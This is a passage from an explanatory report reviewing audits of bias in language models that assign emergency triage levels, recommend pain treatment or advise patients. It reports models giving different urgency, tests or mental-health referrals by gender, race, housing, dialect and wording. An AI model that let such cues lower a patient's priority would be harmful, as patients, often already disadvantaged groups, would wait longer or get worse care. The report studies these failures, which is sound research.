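Some of the revealing words named illnesses that are more common among Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others probably reflect what nurses noticed or chose to write. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" suggested that a patient was white, although these signs matter whatever the patient's skin color, and nurses may be missing them on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients.

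Adam and colleagues also showed 42 doctors ten redacted notes, chosen so that a model had identified the patient's race correctly in four, incorrectly in four and was unsure about two. The doctors were right 54% of the time and usually described their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that doctors supervising a model would not notice it relying on race. That may be true, but the test does not fairly compare doctors with the model, which would not have done well on these ten notes either.

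A triage note, which may be a few lines long, probably also reveals less than the notes used to get these figures. The best models used all the nurses' notes from a patient's stay, an average of 24 in Boston and 119 in New York.

To show how a model could use this information, Adam and colleagues invented a treatment that white patients received more often than equally eligible Black patients. They trained a model to predict who would get it from notes with race redacted. The model's recommendations reproduced about a third of the racial gap in the training data. A gap of 10 percentage points in the data led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points.

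### Names and dialect

A name is an obvious clue to a patient's group and the easiest to remove. Young and Matthews tested whether it affects how models treat pain. They gave 24 configurations of 17 models six short cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. They varied the patient's group either by stating race and sex or by changing the name. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a white man showed a difference that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In 237 of the 238 comparisons that used the clinician's cases, they could rule out a difference in rated pain of more than a quarter of a point.

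The results for opioids are less reassuring, because the six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. A name also suggests age and class, which limits what any name test can establish about race. Still, names do not seem to be an important route in short pain cases with recent models. This may not hold for other tasks, since Young and Matthews cite audits outside medicine in which models disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities.

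Dialect is harder to remove because it appears throughout a person's writing. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made racist decisions about people on the basis of dialect alone. Those decisions concerned matters such as jobs and criminal trials, not medicine, and Young and Matthews list dialect among the cues they did not test. Dialect may matter less in a hospital, where a triage nurse usually paraphrases the patient's account. The risk is greater for a service where patients type in their own symptoms.

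### Spelling, hesitation and tone

Patients who type their own messages also differ in how well they spell and how confident they sound. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether these differences affect the advice patients get. They used 61 messages about cancer and 147 health questions from Reddit, excluding cases in which the patient's sex mattered medically. They altered each message in nine ways intended to preserve its medical content, and gave the versions to four models, including GPT-4. Another program recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home.

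A model can give different answers to the same question. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore re-ran the original messages and subtracted the share of answers that changed, which is the re-run noise. Some of their results follow, in percentage points above that noise.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Changed to it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
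| Dramatic, colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| References to gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The last column covers only cases where the researchers had a doctor's answer for comparison. Dramatic language had the worst effect. Typing errors changed many answers, but the increase in patients told to stay at home was small enough to be due to chance.

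Some changes also affected women more than men. For example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients when messages contained extra spaces. The researchers then removed references to gender and had each model guess whether the writer was a man or a woman. The advice differed between patients guessed to be women and men, which could mean that the models inferred gender and used it in their advice. But an emotional message might lead a model both to guess "woman" and to recommend rest at home, without the guess influencing the advice.

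The researchers edited messages to represent patients who spell poorly or know little English, but no such patients took part. They used a small language model to change tone and gender, and it may have altered more than they intended. They interpret the results as evidence that the models they tested are brittle, and do not claim that a particular style will reliably shift advice in one direction. Brittleness can still be unfair if some patients' messages are less like the tidy text on which developers test their models. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on medical exam questions, then use them for very different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

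### Doubt and blame in the clinician's note

A patient has even less control over what a clinician writes about her. Adam and colleagues cite earlier research which found that notes on Black patients contain more signs of mistrust and more negative descriptions. If such language changes a model's recommendations, it works as a proxy for race. Staff also copy old notes into new ones, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out, so one nurse's remark can reach a model at a later visit.

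Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented clinical notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 neutral passages with ones that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. In one note, they changed a statement that a man "still has 10/10 pain" to one that he was "insisting" that his pain was still a 10. Each model chose one of four treatment plans, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least care to 100 for the most. In the sickle cell case, the plans ranged from a non-opioid painkiller to a large dose of a strong opioid.

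A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less care, and more sentences shifted them further. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. Stigmatising language mattered far more than the patient's stated race, sex or age. A model could therefore treat Black and white patients the same when their notes were the same, and still undertreat Black patients because clinicians more often write about them with suspicion.

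Huang and colleagues kept test results and vital signs the same, but some of their rewording changed other facts as well as the tone. One patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral note, and "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in the other. A doctor might reasonably choose different treatment based on those two notes. The scoring also assumes that more care is better. For a painful knee, the top score required both a scan and a referral to a surgeon, which not every patient needs. The study is strong evidence that wording influences the models, but weaker evidence that the plans they chose were wrong.

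### Cues that carry medical information

A typing error reveals almost nothing about how ill a patient is, so a model that responds to it is making a mistake. Other cues are harder to judge because they reflect both illness and social circumstances.

Arrival by ambulance can act as a proxy for race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that a small OpenAI model rated patients as more urgent if they came by ambulance. In records from a Boston hospital, white patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to have arrived that way, so a model that gives extra weight to the ambulance would favour white patients. This is a small study by a school student, and the sentence telling the model about the ambulance also mentioned a delay in finding transport, which may have affected the ratings, but the reasoning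 is sound. Ambulances do bring many of the sickest patients, but the paramedics' findings are a better guide to urgency than the vehicle.

Aljohani and colleagues argue that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change an ESI level unless they affect how ill the patient is or how much staff can find out about her. For example, a patient who needs an interpreter may have symptoms that nobody has yet understood, which is a reason for caution. Recent hospital stays and danger at home are more likely to be relevant in themselves.

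Whether a cue helps or harms a patient depends largely on whether the model treats it as a reason for more or less urgent care. An uninsured patient may have put off coming to hospital and be sicker than she looks, so treating her as somewhat more urgent could compensate for unequal access to care. But if past uninsured patients had fewer tests because they could not pay, a model trained on their records might learn that such patients need less. Homelessness can make a minor wound dangerous, because the patient has nowhere clean to recover, but it can also lead staff to suspect that he only wants a bed. A psychiatric history is vital if someone is suicidal, but it can also mislead staff into blaming chest pain on anxiety.

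Earlier emergency visits can be a good reason to rate a patient as more urgent or as less urgent. Suppose a woman arrives with abdominal pain for the fourth time in a month. If doctors sent her home three times without a diagnosis, they may have missed something, and she should perhaps be seen sooner. If they scanned her twice and found nothing, she may need fewer tests today. A less urgent level could then be correct, because ESI levels 3 to 5 depend on how many tests and treatments a stable patient is likely to need. In both cases the earlier visits are evidence about her present illness, and using them is ordinary good medicine.

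How often people go to an emergency department depends partly on whether they can see a doctor elsewhere. In the 2019 care-management study, Black patients made more emergency visits than white patients but fewer outpatient visits. A model that has learned to treat frequent visitors as less urgent would make Black patients wait longer, partly because they have less access to ordinary appointments. A patient's earlier visits may not be reassuring either, if staff did not take her seriously enough to order a scan.

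The argument for using her history depends on what doctors found at those visits, which a bare count does not include. A model that has only the count should not use it to lower her priority. But raising everyone's priority to be safe makes other patients wait longer. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues in which psychiatric history, homelessness and frequent visits caused harmful changes in priority, whereas race, language and insurance did not.

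### Deleting, rewriting or ignoring the cue

Removing names and explicit mentions of race from a note loses little clinical information, but plenty of information about race remains, as the redacted nurses' notes showed. Removing more of it means deleting symptoms such as "pale" and "bruising", which are clues to race but can also be signs of bleeding. Deleting a patient's sex could hide a possible ectopic pregnancy, which the ESI criteria in Zhang's prompt place at level 2.

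Deleting mentions of a patient's group can also change a model's answers. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed references to gender from cases where sex had no medical relevance, more answers changed than when they added typing errors. A hospital that deletes race everywhere also can no longer check whether its model treats Black patients worse, so it would do better to hide race from the model and keep it in a separate file for audits.

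Rewriting notes in neutral language is a more direct way to address stigmatising remarks. Huang and colleagues tested this on the most biased model for each of the four illnesses, giving it definitions of such language and having it rewrite the note before choosing a treatment. This worked less well than letting the model reason at greater length, and neither method removed the bias.

A fine-tuned model might find more of the stigmatizing language. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports 97.2% accuracy for one such model on intensive-care notes and 97.9% on notes from a second health system. Subtle wording is harder to test. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* acknowledges that its test sentences all contained words chosen in advance, so its results may not apply to implicit forms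 of stigma.

Even a perfect detector could not always supply the right replacement. One of Huang and colleagues' notes describes "poor effort" when a patient moves a joint, and the neutral version attributes the limited movement to discomfort. Only the person who examined the patient can know which is accurate. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares how clinicians and models react to changes in a case's gender, style and format, also warns that changing the form of a text can hide clinical information. A hospital should keep the original note, especially because it may be the only evidence that staff disbelieved a patient.

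The easiest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore irrelevant details. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested this on six models in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, using two invented epilepsy cases, each with an affluent and a poor version of the patient. In one pair, a banker from Texas and an undocumented migrant in dirty clothes had identical seizures. Without the instruction, the models diagnosed the affluent patient correctly 58% of the time and the poor patient 13%. With it, they were correct 68% and 42% of the time. In the treatment case, the gap between the affluent and poor patients fell from 25 percentage points to 8.

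Results varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Gemini 3 Pro went from never diagnosing the poor patient correctly to always doing so, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 30% to 0%. Each figure for a single model is based on only ten answers. The affluent patient was always a man and the poor patient always a woman, and sex may be relevant to the diagnosis because seizure-like episodes with psychological causes are more common in women. The instruction did not specify which facts were irrelevant.

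Aljohani and colleagues instead gave the models a list of details to ignore, including insurance, housing, earlier emergency visits and psychiatric history. Adding a line about the patient still changed many answers. One small model changed its ESI level in 19% of cases when told that the patient spoke English, and in 26% when told that she needed an interpreter. Every model received the list, so the study cannot show how much it helped. Aljohani and colleagues also told the models to disregard recent hospital stays and danger at home unless the case explicitly made them urgent, although they themselves consider these details sometimes relevant.

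Fine-tuning the same small model worked better. Across all the added details, the share of answers that changed fell from 16% to 5%. The model still responded to new information, always choosing a more urgent level when the researchers added that the patient was having a seizure. But it had learned its levels from nurses. If nurses undertriage a group, giving its members less urgent levels than their conditions warrant, the model can repeat the error in its first answer and keep that answer when someone adds a line about insurance.

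## Language models that assign emergency urgency: what the audits found

Many people already ask a language model how urgently they need care. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a free service for the public that, among other things, recommends how soon a user should see a clinician. It has reached millions of users, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). No nurse or doctor checks the recommendation before the user acts on it.

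Tens of thousands of US physicians also look up information every day using OpenEvidence, a language model that bases its answers on medical literature, according to *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*. There is much less evidence of emergency departments letting language models decide which patients go first. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes hospitals as piloting them to support triage staff. The Mount Sinai researchers behind the largest audit also planned hospital pilots, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* An October 2026 review, *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, concludes that symptom checkers and remote triage work best as extra help when patients first seek care, with clinicians still in charge.

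The main audits all used written cases, so no patient was waiting on the answer.

### How nurses assign the five levels

A nurse assigning an ESI level checks for the most urgent cases first. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment. Level 2 is for those who are at high risk, confused or hard to rouse, or in severe pain or distress. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, a scan or intravenous fluids. Patients likely to need two or more are level 3, those likely to need one are level 4, and the rest are level 5.

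Assigning an urgency level involves much judgement. Young and Matthews note that the official handbook allows for the nurse's overall impression at several points, especially in the choice between levels 2 and 3. In the Boston hospital records that Young and Matthews used, nurses had put 87% of visits at one of these two levels.

Aljohani and colleagues cite studies of both adults and children for the group differences in nurses' levels mentioned earlier. Young and Matthews cite a comparison of matched cases in which African American patients got less urgent levels than white patients and waited longer. A raw difference between groups would prove little, because groups come to hospital with different illnesses. Matching partly corrects for this. One of the children's studies instead looked only at visits that ended in admission, so every child was at least ill enough to need a bed.

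Agreement with nurses is therefore not enough to show that a model is fair. Auditors often use a swap test, in which they change only the patient's stated or implied group and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Thirty-two descriptions of the same patient

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues tested nine commercial and open models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions that described the patient differently, for instance by race, income, housing or sexual orientation, and in one version with no such description. The models had to decide how urgent the case was, what further tests to do, how intensively to treat the patient and whether to recommend a mental-health assessment. They gave more than 1.7 million answers in total.

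The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental-health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The summary puts the rate of mental-health recommendations for LGBTQIA+ groups at about six to seven times the rate for other groups. The models were also significantly more likely to recommend advanced imaging for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled low- or middle-income. These patterns appeared in all nine models.

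Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the researchers compared these answers with each model's answer to the unlabelled case and with a baseline from physicians. The physician baseline matters because a label could, by chance, move a model's answer closer to the right one. By both comparisons, the models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment and mental-health assessments more often for the labelled groups.

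For Black patients, this is the reverse of the 2019 care-management score, which understated their need. It can still cause harm, because an invasive procedure carries risks and a psychiatric assessment can lead staff to look for the wrong cause when someone has come in with chest pain. The imaging result is more like the 2019 score, since people who already get more care would get even more. The models may have learned this from text that reflects who has been able to pay for scans, but a swap test can't establish where they learned it.

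A baseline also doesn't show whether doctors would change their answers if the case were reworded. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,356 judgements from ten doctors. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound colourful or anxious, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. Doctors and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral.

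On the unaltered cases, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's rate by 10.1 percentage points, a much larger drop than the doctors had. In a second analysis, Gourabathina and colleagues kept only cases in which the doctors' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over all the edits, GPT-4o's rate fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. This analysis makes the doctors look more stable than they were, because it selects cases on which they were stable. It is still useful for judging the models, because the edits in these cases are less likely to have changed the medical facts.

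### The same patient as a man and as a woman

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews used records from a Boston emergency department to build cases that listed a patient's age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. The records contained no names, so they added a first name typical of the patient's gender and race. They then wrote a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a new name from the same racial group, and changed nothing else. Five models assigned ESI levels to 9,346 pairs. Young and Matthews had decided beforehand that if no more than 5% of answers changed, they would attribute the changes to chance.

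| Model | Twins got different levels | Woman's level less urgent | Man's level less urgent | Different levels with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

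The columns for women and men are derived from the ratios that Young and Matthews report. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral did not clearly disadvantage either sex, and Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men. The gap was widest for chest pain, where DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

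The last column changes how one should read the first. Once the name, age and gender are gone, the two cases in a pair should be identical, so any remaining difference is probably re-run noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron that noise is about as large as the original rate, or larger. Nemotron's 43.8%, the most striking number in the audit, therefore says little about gender. (Young and Matthews measured re-run noise directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.)

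The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random noise would not consistently disadvantage women. DeepSeek's changes went against women and men equally often when the identifying details were missing, but went against women about twice as often as men when the details were present. Changing only the word for the patient's gender, while keeping the name, produced a ratio of 1.57. Replacing the name with another of the same gender and race also changed 9.9% of DeepSeek's answers, but in no particular direction.

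Young and Matthews call their effect substantially larger than the one in an earlier study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, but they compare a ratio with a percentage. In the Bordeaux study, identical patients got a less severe score about 2.1% more often when described as female. Subtracting the men's figures from the women's in Young and Matthews's results gives 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini, which doesn't look very different from the Bordeaux result.

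### Race and age in the gender swap

The ratio of changes against women to changes against men also varied by race and age.

| Patients | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.12 |
| Black | 1.46 | 1.92 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 1.40 | 2.79 | 1.11 |
| Asian | 1.14 | 2.47 | 0.77 |
| Aged 18–44 | 0.91 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Aged 45–64 | 1.66 | 2.90 | 1.16 |
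| Aged 65 and over | 2.13 | 1.97 | 1.68 |

Young and Matthews never changed a patient's race. The table compares women with men within each racial group, so we can't use it to determine whether a model treats Black patients worse than white ones. I also wouldn't conclude much from the differences between the groups.

If the sample had the hospital's racial mix, DeepSeek's ratios for Hispanic and Asian patients are based on only about 100 and 60 changed pairs, respectively.

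With Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano, the disadvantage to women grew with age, and with DeepSeek it peaked in middle age. In human care for heart attacks, the disadvantage has tended to be greatest for younger women. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 who were in hospital with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age, a gap that had closed by the mid-seventies. An auditor who looked only for this known human bias would have focused on younger women and missed the ages at which the models disadvantaged women most.

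Young and Matthews caution that these rates measure disagreement between a model's answers, not harm. Nobody established which twin had the right urgency level, or whether the wrong one would have harmed anyone. The written cases also lack much of what a triage nurse can see, such as whether the patient can walk or is struggling to breathe.

The models weren't very good at assigning urgency levels. Gemini agreed with the nurse 44% of the time, and the others agreed 35 to 37% of the time. Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had rated level 1. The sample deliberately included many of these rare, very urgent cases, so the overall figures would differ in an ordinary department. Even so, a hospital would have good reason to reject these models for their inaccuracy, regardless of any gender bias.

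Young and Matthews also tried telling the models to ignore demographics. This lowered Gemini's ratio slightly, from 1.34 to 1.10, but Gemini changed just as many answers as before. The share of changed answers rose from 12.7% to 34.3% with Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% with GPT-4.1 Nano. Asking the models to reason step by step worked no better, and with that prompt Gemini put 93% of patients at level 1.

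### One added phrase

Telling models to disregard such details did not work reliably for Aljohani and colleagues either, as noted earlier. Their audit, from October 2026, used 352 children's cases from a hospital's records. They first got each model's level for the plain case, then added a single line, such as one stating that the child was uninsured, and asked again. For case i and added phrase j, the shift is

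ΔESI(i, j) = level with phrase j − level without it

A child who goes from level 3 to level 4 has a shift of +1 and would wait longer. Writing P for the share of cases, the audit then counts

undertriage shifts = P(ΔESI > 0)

overtriage shifts = P(ΔESI < 0)

significant shifts = P(|ΔESI| > 1)

Before adding any words to the cases, the researchers also ran every model five times on the same cases to check whether its answers varied. They dropped one of the ten models because it gave the same answer all five times in under 4% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B, the small model they later fine-tuned, gave the same answers every time, both before and after fine-tuning, so the shifts in its answers must come from the added words.

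The figures given earlier, 16% before fine-tuning and 5% after, are this model's averages over all the phrases (16.02% and 5.27%). GPT-OSS-120B changed 40.75% of its answers despite being far larger, and a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, changed 41.18%.

The paired phrases show why 16% is not the rate at which the model discriminates. These are the results for the original Qwen model.

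| Added phrase | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Commercial insurance | 19.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Uninsured | 19.6% | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

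Describing a child as white changed 56 of the 352 answers, and describing the child as Black changed 67. Both descriptions lowered the urgency rating slightly more often than they raised it. Most of these changes therefore probably came from adding a line at all, and few from which race it mentioned. The audit didn't test a meaningless phrase, which would have been a good check on this.

These rates also don't show how many children would get one level if described as white and another if described as Black. The number could be as low as 11 or as high as 123, depending on whether the two phrases changed the level for mostly the same children or entirely different ones. Aljohani and colleagues could find the number by comparing the two versions of each case.

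The two housing phrases changed almost the same number of answers, but stable housing nearly always lowered the urgency rating, while homelessness usually raised it. This agrees with Omar and colleagues' finding that models rated homeless patients as more urgent. Language shows the same pattern less strongly. For housing, the count of changed answers hides a real effect of the phrase's content, whereas for race it makes a small difference look large.

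Fine-tuning removed most of these differences. Afterwards, the white phrase changed 4.8% of answers and the Black phrase 4.3%, while the English phrase changed 6.3% and the interpreter phrase 5.4%. About three quarters of the remaining shifts were towards a less urgent level, which is the less safe direction.

A phrase describing a busy night or weekend affected the fine-tuned model most, changing 13.4% of its answers, mostly to a less urgent level. Aljohani and colleagues worry that the model may lower patients' priority when a department is under strain. But describing the department as quiet lowered the assigned urgency in 9.9% of cases, compared with 6.0% when it was described as crowded.

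Aljohani and colleagues repeated the audit on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, and the fine-tuned model was again among the most stable. But its training data had also included 245 handbook-style cases. If these were the same cases, the second test is much less independent than it appears.

### Consumer chatbots

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, the week it launched. They wrote 60 cases in the voice of a patient and gave the chatbot 16 versions of each. The patient was Black or white and a man or a woman. In half the versions a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and in half the patient mentioned a barrier to care, such as insurance, transport or work. The chatbot had to choose among staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

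Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect. Among urgent cases with one clearly correct answer, the chatbot undertriaged 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 white patients. It undertriaged 19 women and 16 men. Patients who mentioned a barrier were undertriaged slightly less often than those who didn't (16 versus 19).

This null result is not reassuring, because the data are compatible with Black patients having an undertriage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than that of white patients. In the case of a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, the chatbot undertriaged four of the eight versions in which he was Black and one of the eight in which he was white. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time, so it does not establish a racial difference, but a real difference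 of that size would matter a great deal.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also stated race only for Black patients, as the prompts in its supplement show. The "white" versions didn't mention race. The test therefore compared adding the word "Black" with adding nothing, and the paired phrases in the children's audit make that comparison hard to interpret.

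In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the extra shifts stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable.

News coverage focused on another result, that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that the undertriage rate depends heavily on how the model has to answer. They gave several models their own asthma case. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended it in all 25 when it could answer freely. The effect was reversed on the original cases, where six newer models undertriaged 17% of emergencies with the original prompt and 50% when they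 answered a patient-style message in their own words.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested two models on all 16 versions of each emergency, without test results. GPT-5.2 sent every patient to the emergency department, regardless of race, sex or barrier. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied most when a relative had played down the symptoms. For these two illnesses, the wording of the question and a relative's opinion seem to matter more than the patient's group.

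### A headache at 25

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) reports a much larger gap between men and women. Wong gave three models the same message from a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the stated age and gender. Each model answered each version 30 times. The figures below are the shares of answers that recommended the emergency department.

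| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong suggests that the models infer a likely illness before assigning urgency. The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. In young women, a common cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which doctors usually manage outside hospital. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men. The models' answers were more likely to mention a possible tumour when the patient was a man. The gap disappears at 65, which fits this explanation because the condition mostly affects women of childbearing age.

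The diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because Claude gave it to 87% of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency department.

Sex is relevant to the diagnosis here, so a model that ignored it would diagnose less accurately. Wong argues that sex should not affect the urgency, because the condition can cause permanent blindness and these symptoms need prompt investigation whatever the cause. That is a strong argument, but Wong didn't ask any clinicians which patients should go to the emergency department. Many of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment for women also described the appointment as urgent. The models may have understated the urgency for women, overstated it for men, or both.

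Thirty answers to one message are good evidence of how a model responds to that message, but very little evidence of how it responds to other complaints. *EQUITRIAGE*, which covered many complaints, found that an earlier Gemini model disadvantaged older women but not younger ones.

### Whether newer models do better

Every model in these audits is at least a generation behind the strongest models of December 2026. The three models Wong tested are among the most recent. The nine that Omar and colleagues tested all date from before April 2025, and the Qwen model that Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned is older than many of the commercial models.

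In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the 32-label test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement in fairness over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, whereas GPT-4o had recommended it in 41 to 73% of cases for similar groups. GPT-5 also assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several marginalised groups.

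OpenEvidence did better on part of the same test. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, its recommendations on triage, tests and treatment were consistent, but its mental-health screening advice again varied by label. It recommended screening in 9% of cases with no label, 22 to 24% of those labelled transgender, and 78 to 87% of those labelled homeless. Some of this difference may be defensible, since homeless people have high rates of mental illness, but the cases were otherwise identical.

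The direction of the effect can depend on the complaint. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented cases of dizziness. Adding a label made some mental-health referrals less common.

Models released in 2026 still differ widely in overall safety. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Fewer errors overall would help every group, but the remaining errors could still affect some groups more than others.

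The model that answers the public's questions may not be a company's best one. Wong tested cheaper, faster models because developers are more likely to build them into symptom checkers. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study log, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini.

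## What changing the patient's stated group can and cannot reveal

The pain audit described earlier, which Young and Matthews ran in November 2026, found no difference by race or sex that remained after correction across the whole study. But answers varied widely among its 24 configurations, which included some models at more than one reasoning setting. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the white man got the higher of two opioid doses in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

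A swap test can't detect that a model recommends the high dose for nearly everyone, because such a model treats every group alike. The clinician chose the low dose in all 50 cases, although a higher dose may be right for some of those patients. Two versions of the same model, Google's Gemma 3, also differed. The one run by a commercial service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the compressed copy Young and Matthews ran on their own computer. If hospitals in richer and poorer areas used different versions, their patients could get unequal treatment even if each version had passed a swap test.

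### How the pain audit compared patients

The *seed* is a number that fixes a language model's random draws, so the same prompt with the same seed should produce the same answer. Young and Matthews compared each patient with the white man using the same case and seed.

Using the same random seed for both versions of a prompt can remove a lot of noise. One Mistral model changed its decision about strong opioids 17% of the time when an identical prompt was re-run with a new seed. Changing both the seed and the patient's stated group changed the decision 19% of the time, while changing only the group changed it 8% of the time. But matching seeds made no difference for half of the configurations that accepted a seed, and two models did not accept one.

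In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the cases, and the four models they tried copied that number in 61 to 100% of their answers. Copied ratings can't reveal whether a model is biased in judging pain, so the main audit described only the patient's behavior, such as pacing and grimacing.

A comparison may show no significant difference only because it is too small to detect one. To show that two groups get practically the same answer, an auditor chooses a *margin*, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and checks whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. Young and Matthews chose one point on the ten-point pain scale, which is half the change that usually matters to patients with chronic pain. Every difference in rated pain across the 24 configurations passed this test. They acknowledge that one point is generous, but nearly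 all the differences on the clinician's cases also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point.

The margin for opioids was 10 percentage points, and the results were much less conclusive. On the six short cases, the intervals for strong opioids ran from 25 points below the white man's rate to 20 points above it. None of the four models in that part of the audit passed. On the clinician's 50 cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often the model offered an opioid passed with the 10-point margin, but only 170 passed with a 5-point margin.

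The opioid decision matters more to the patient than the pain rating, but the audit's result on it is less firm. One reason is that a yes-or-no decision carries less information than a rating, so it takes more cases to measure precisely. Another is that nine of the 17 configurations tested on the clinician's cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often. The result on pain ratings is firmer, but the ratings hardly varied for any reason, which weakens that result too. A small Llama model, for example, gave the same rating to every patient with a given short case.

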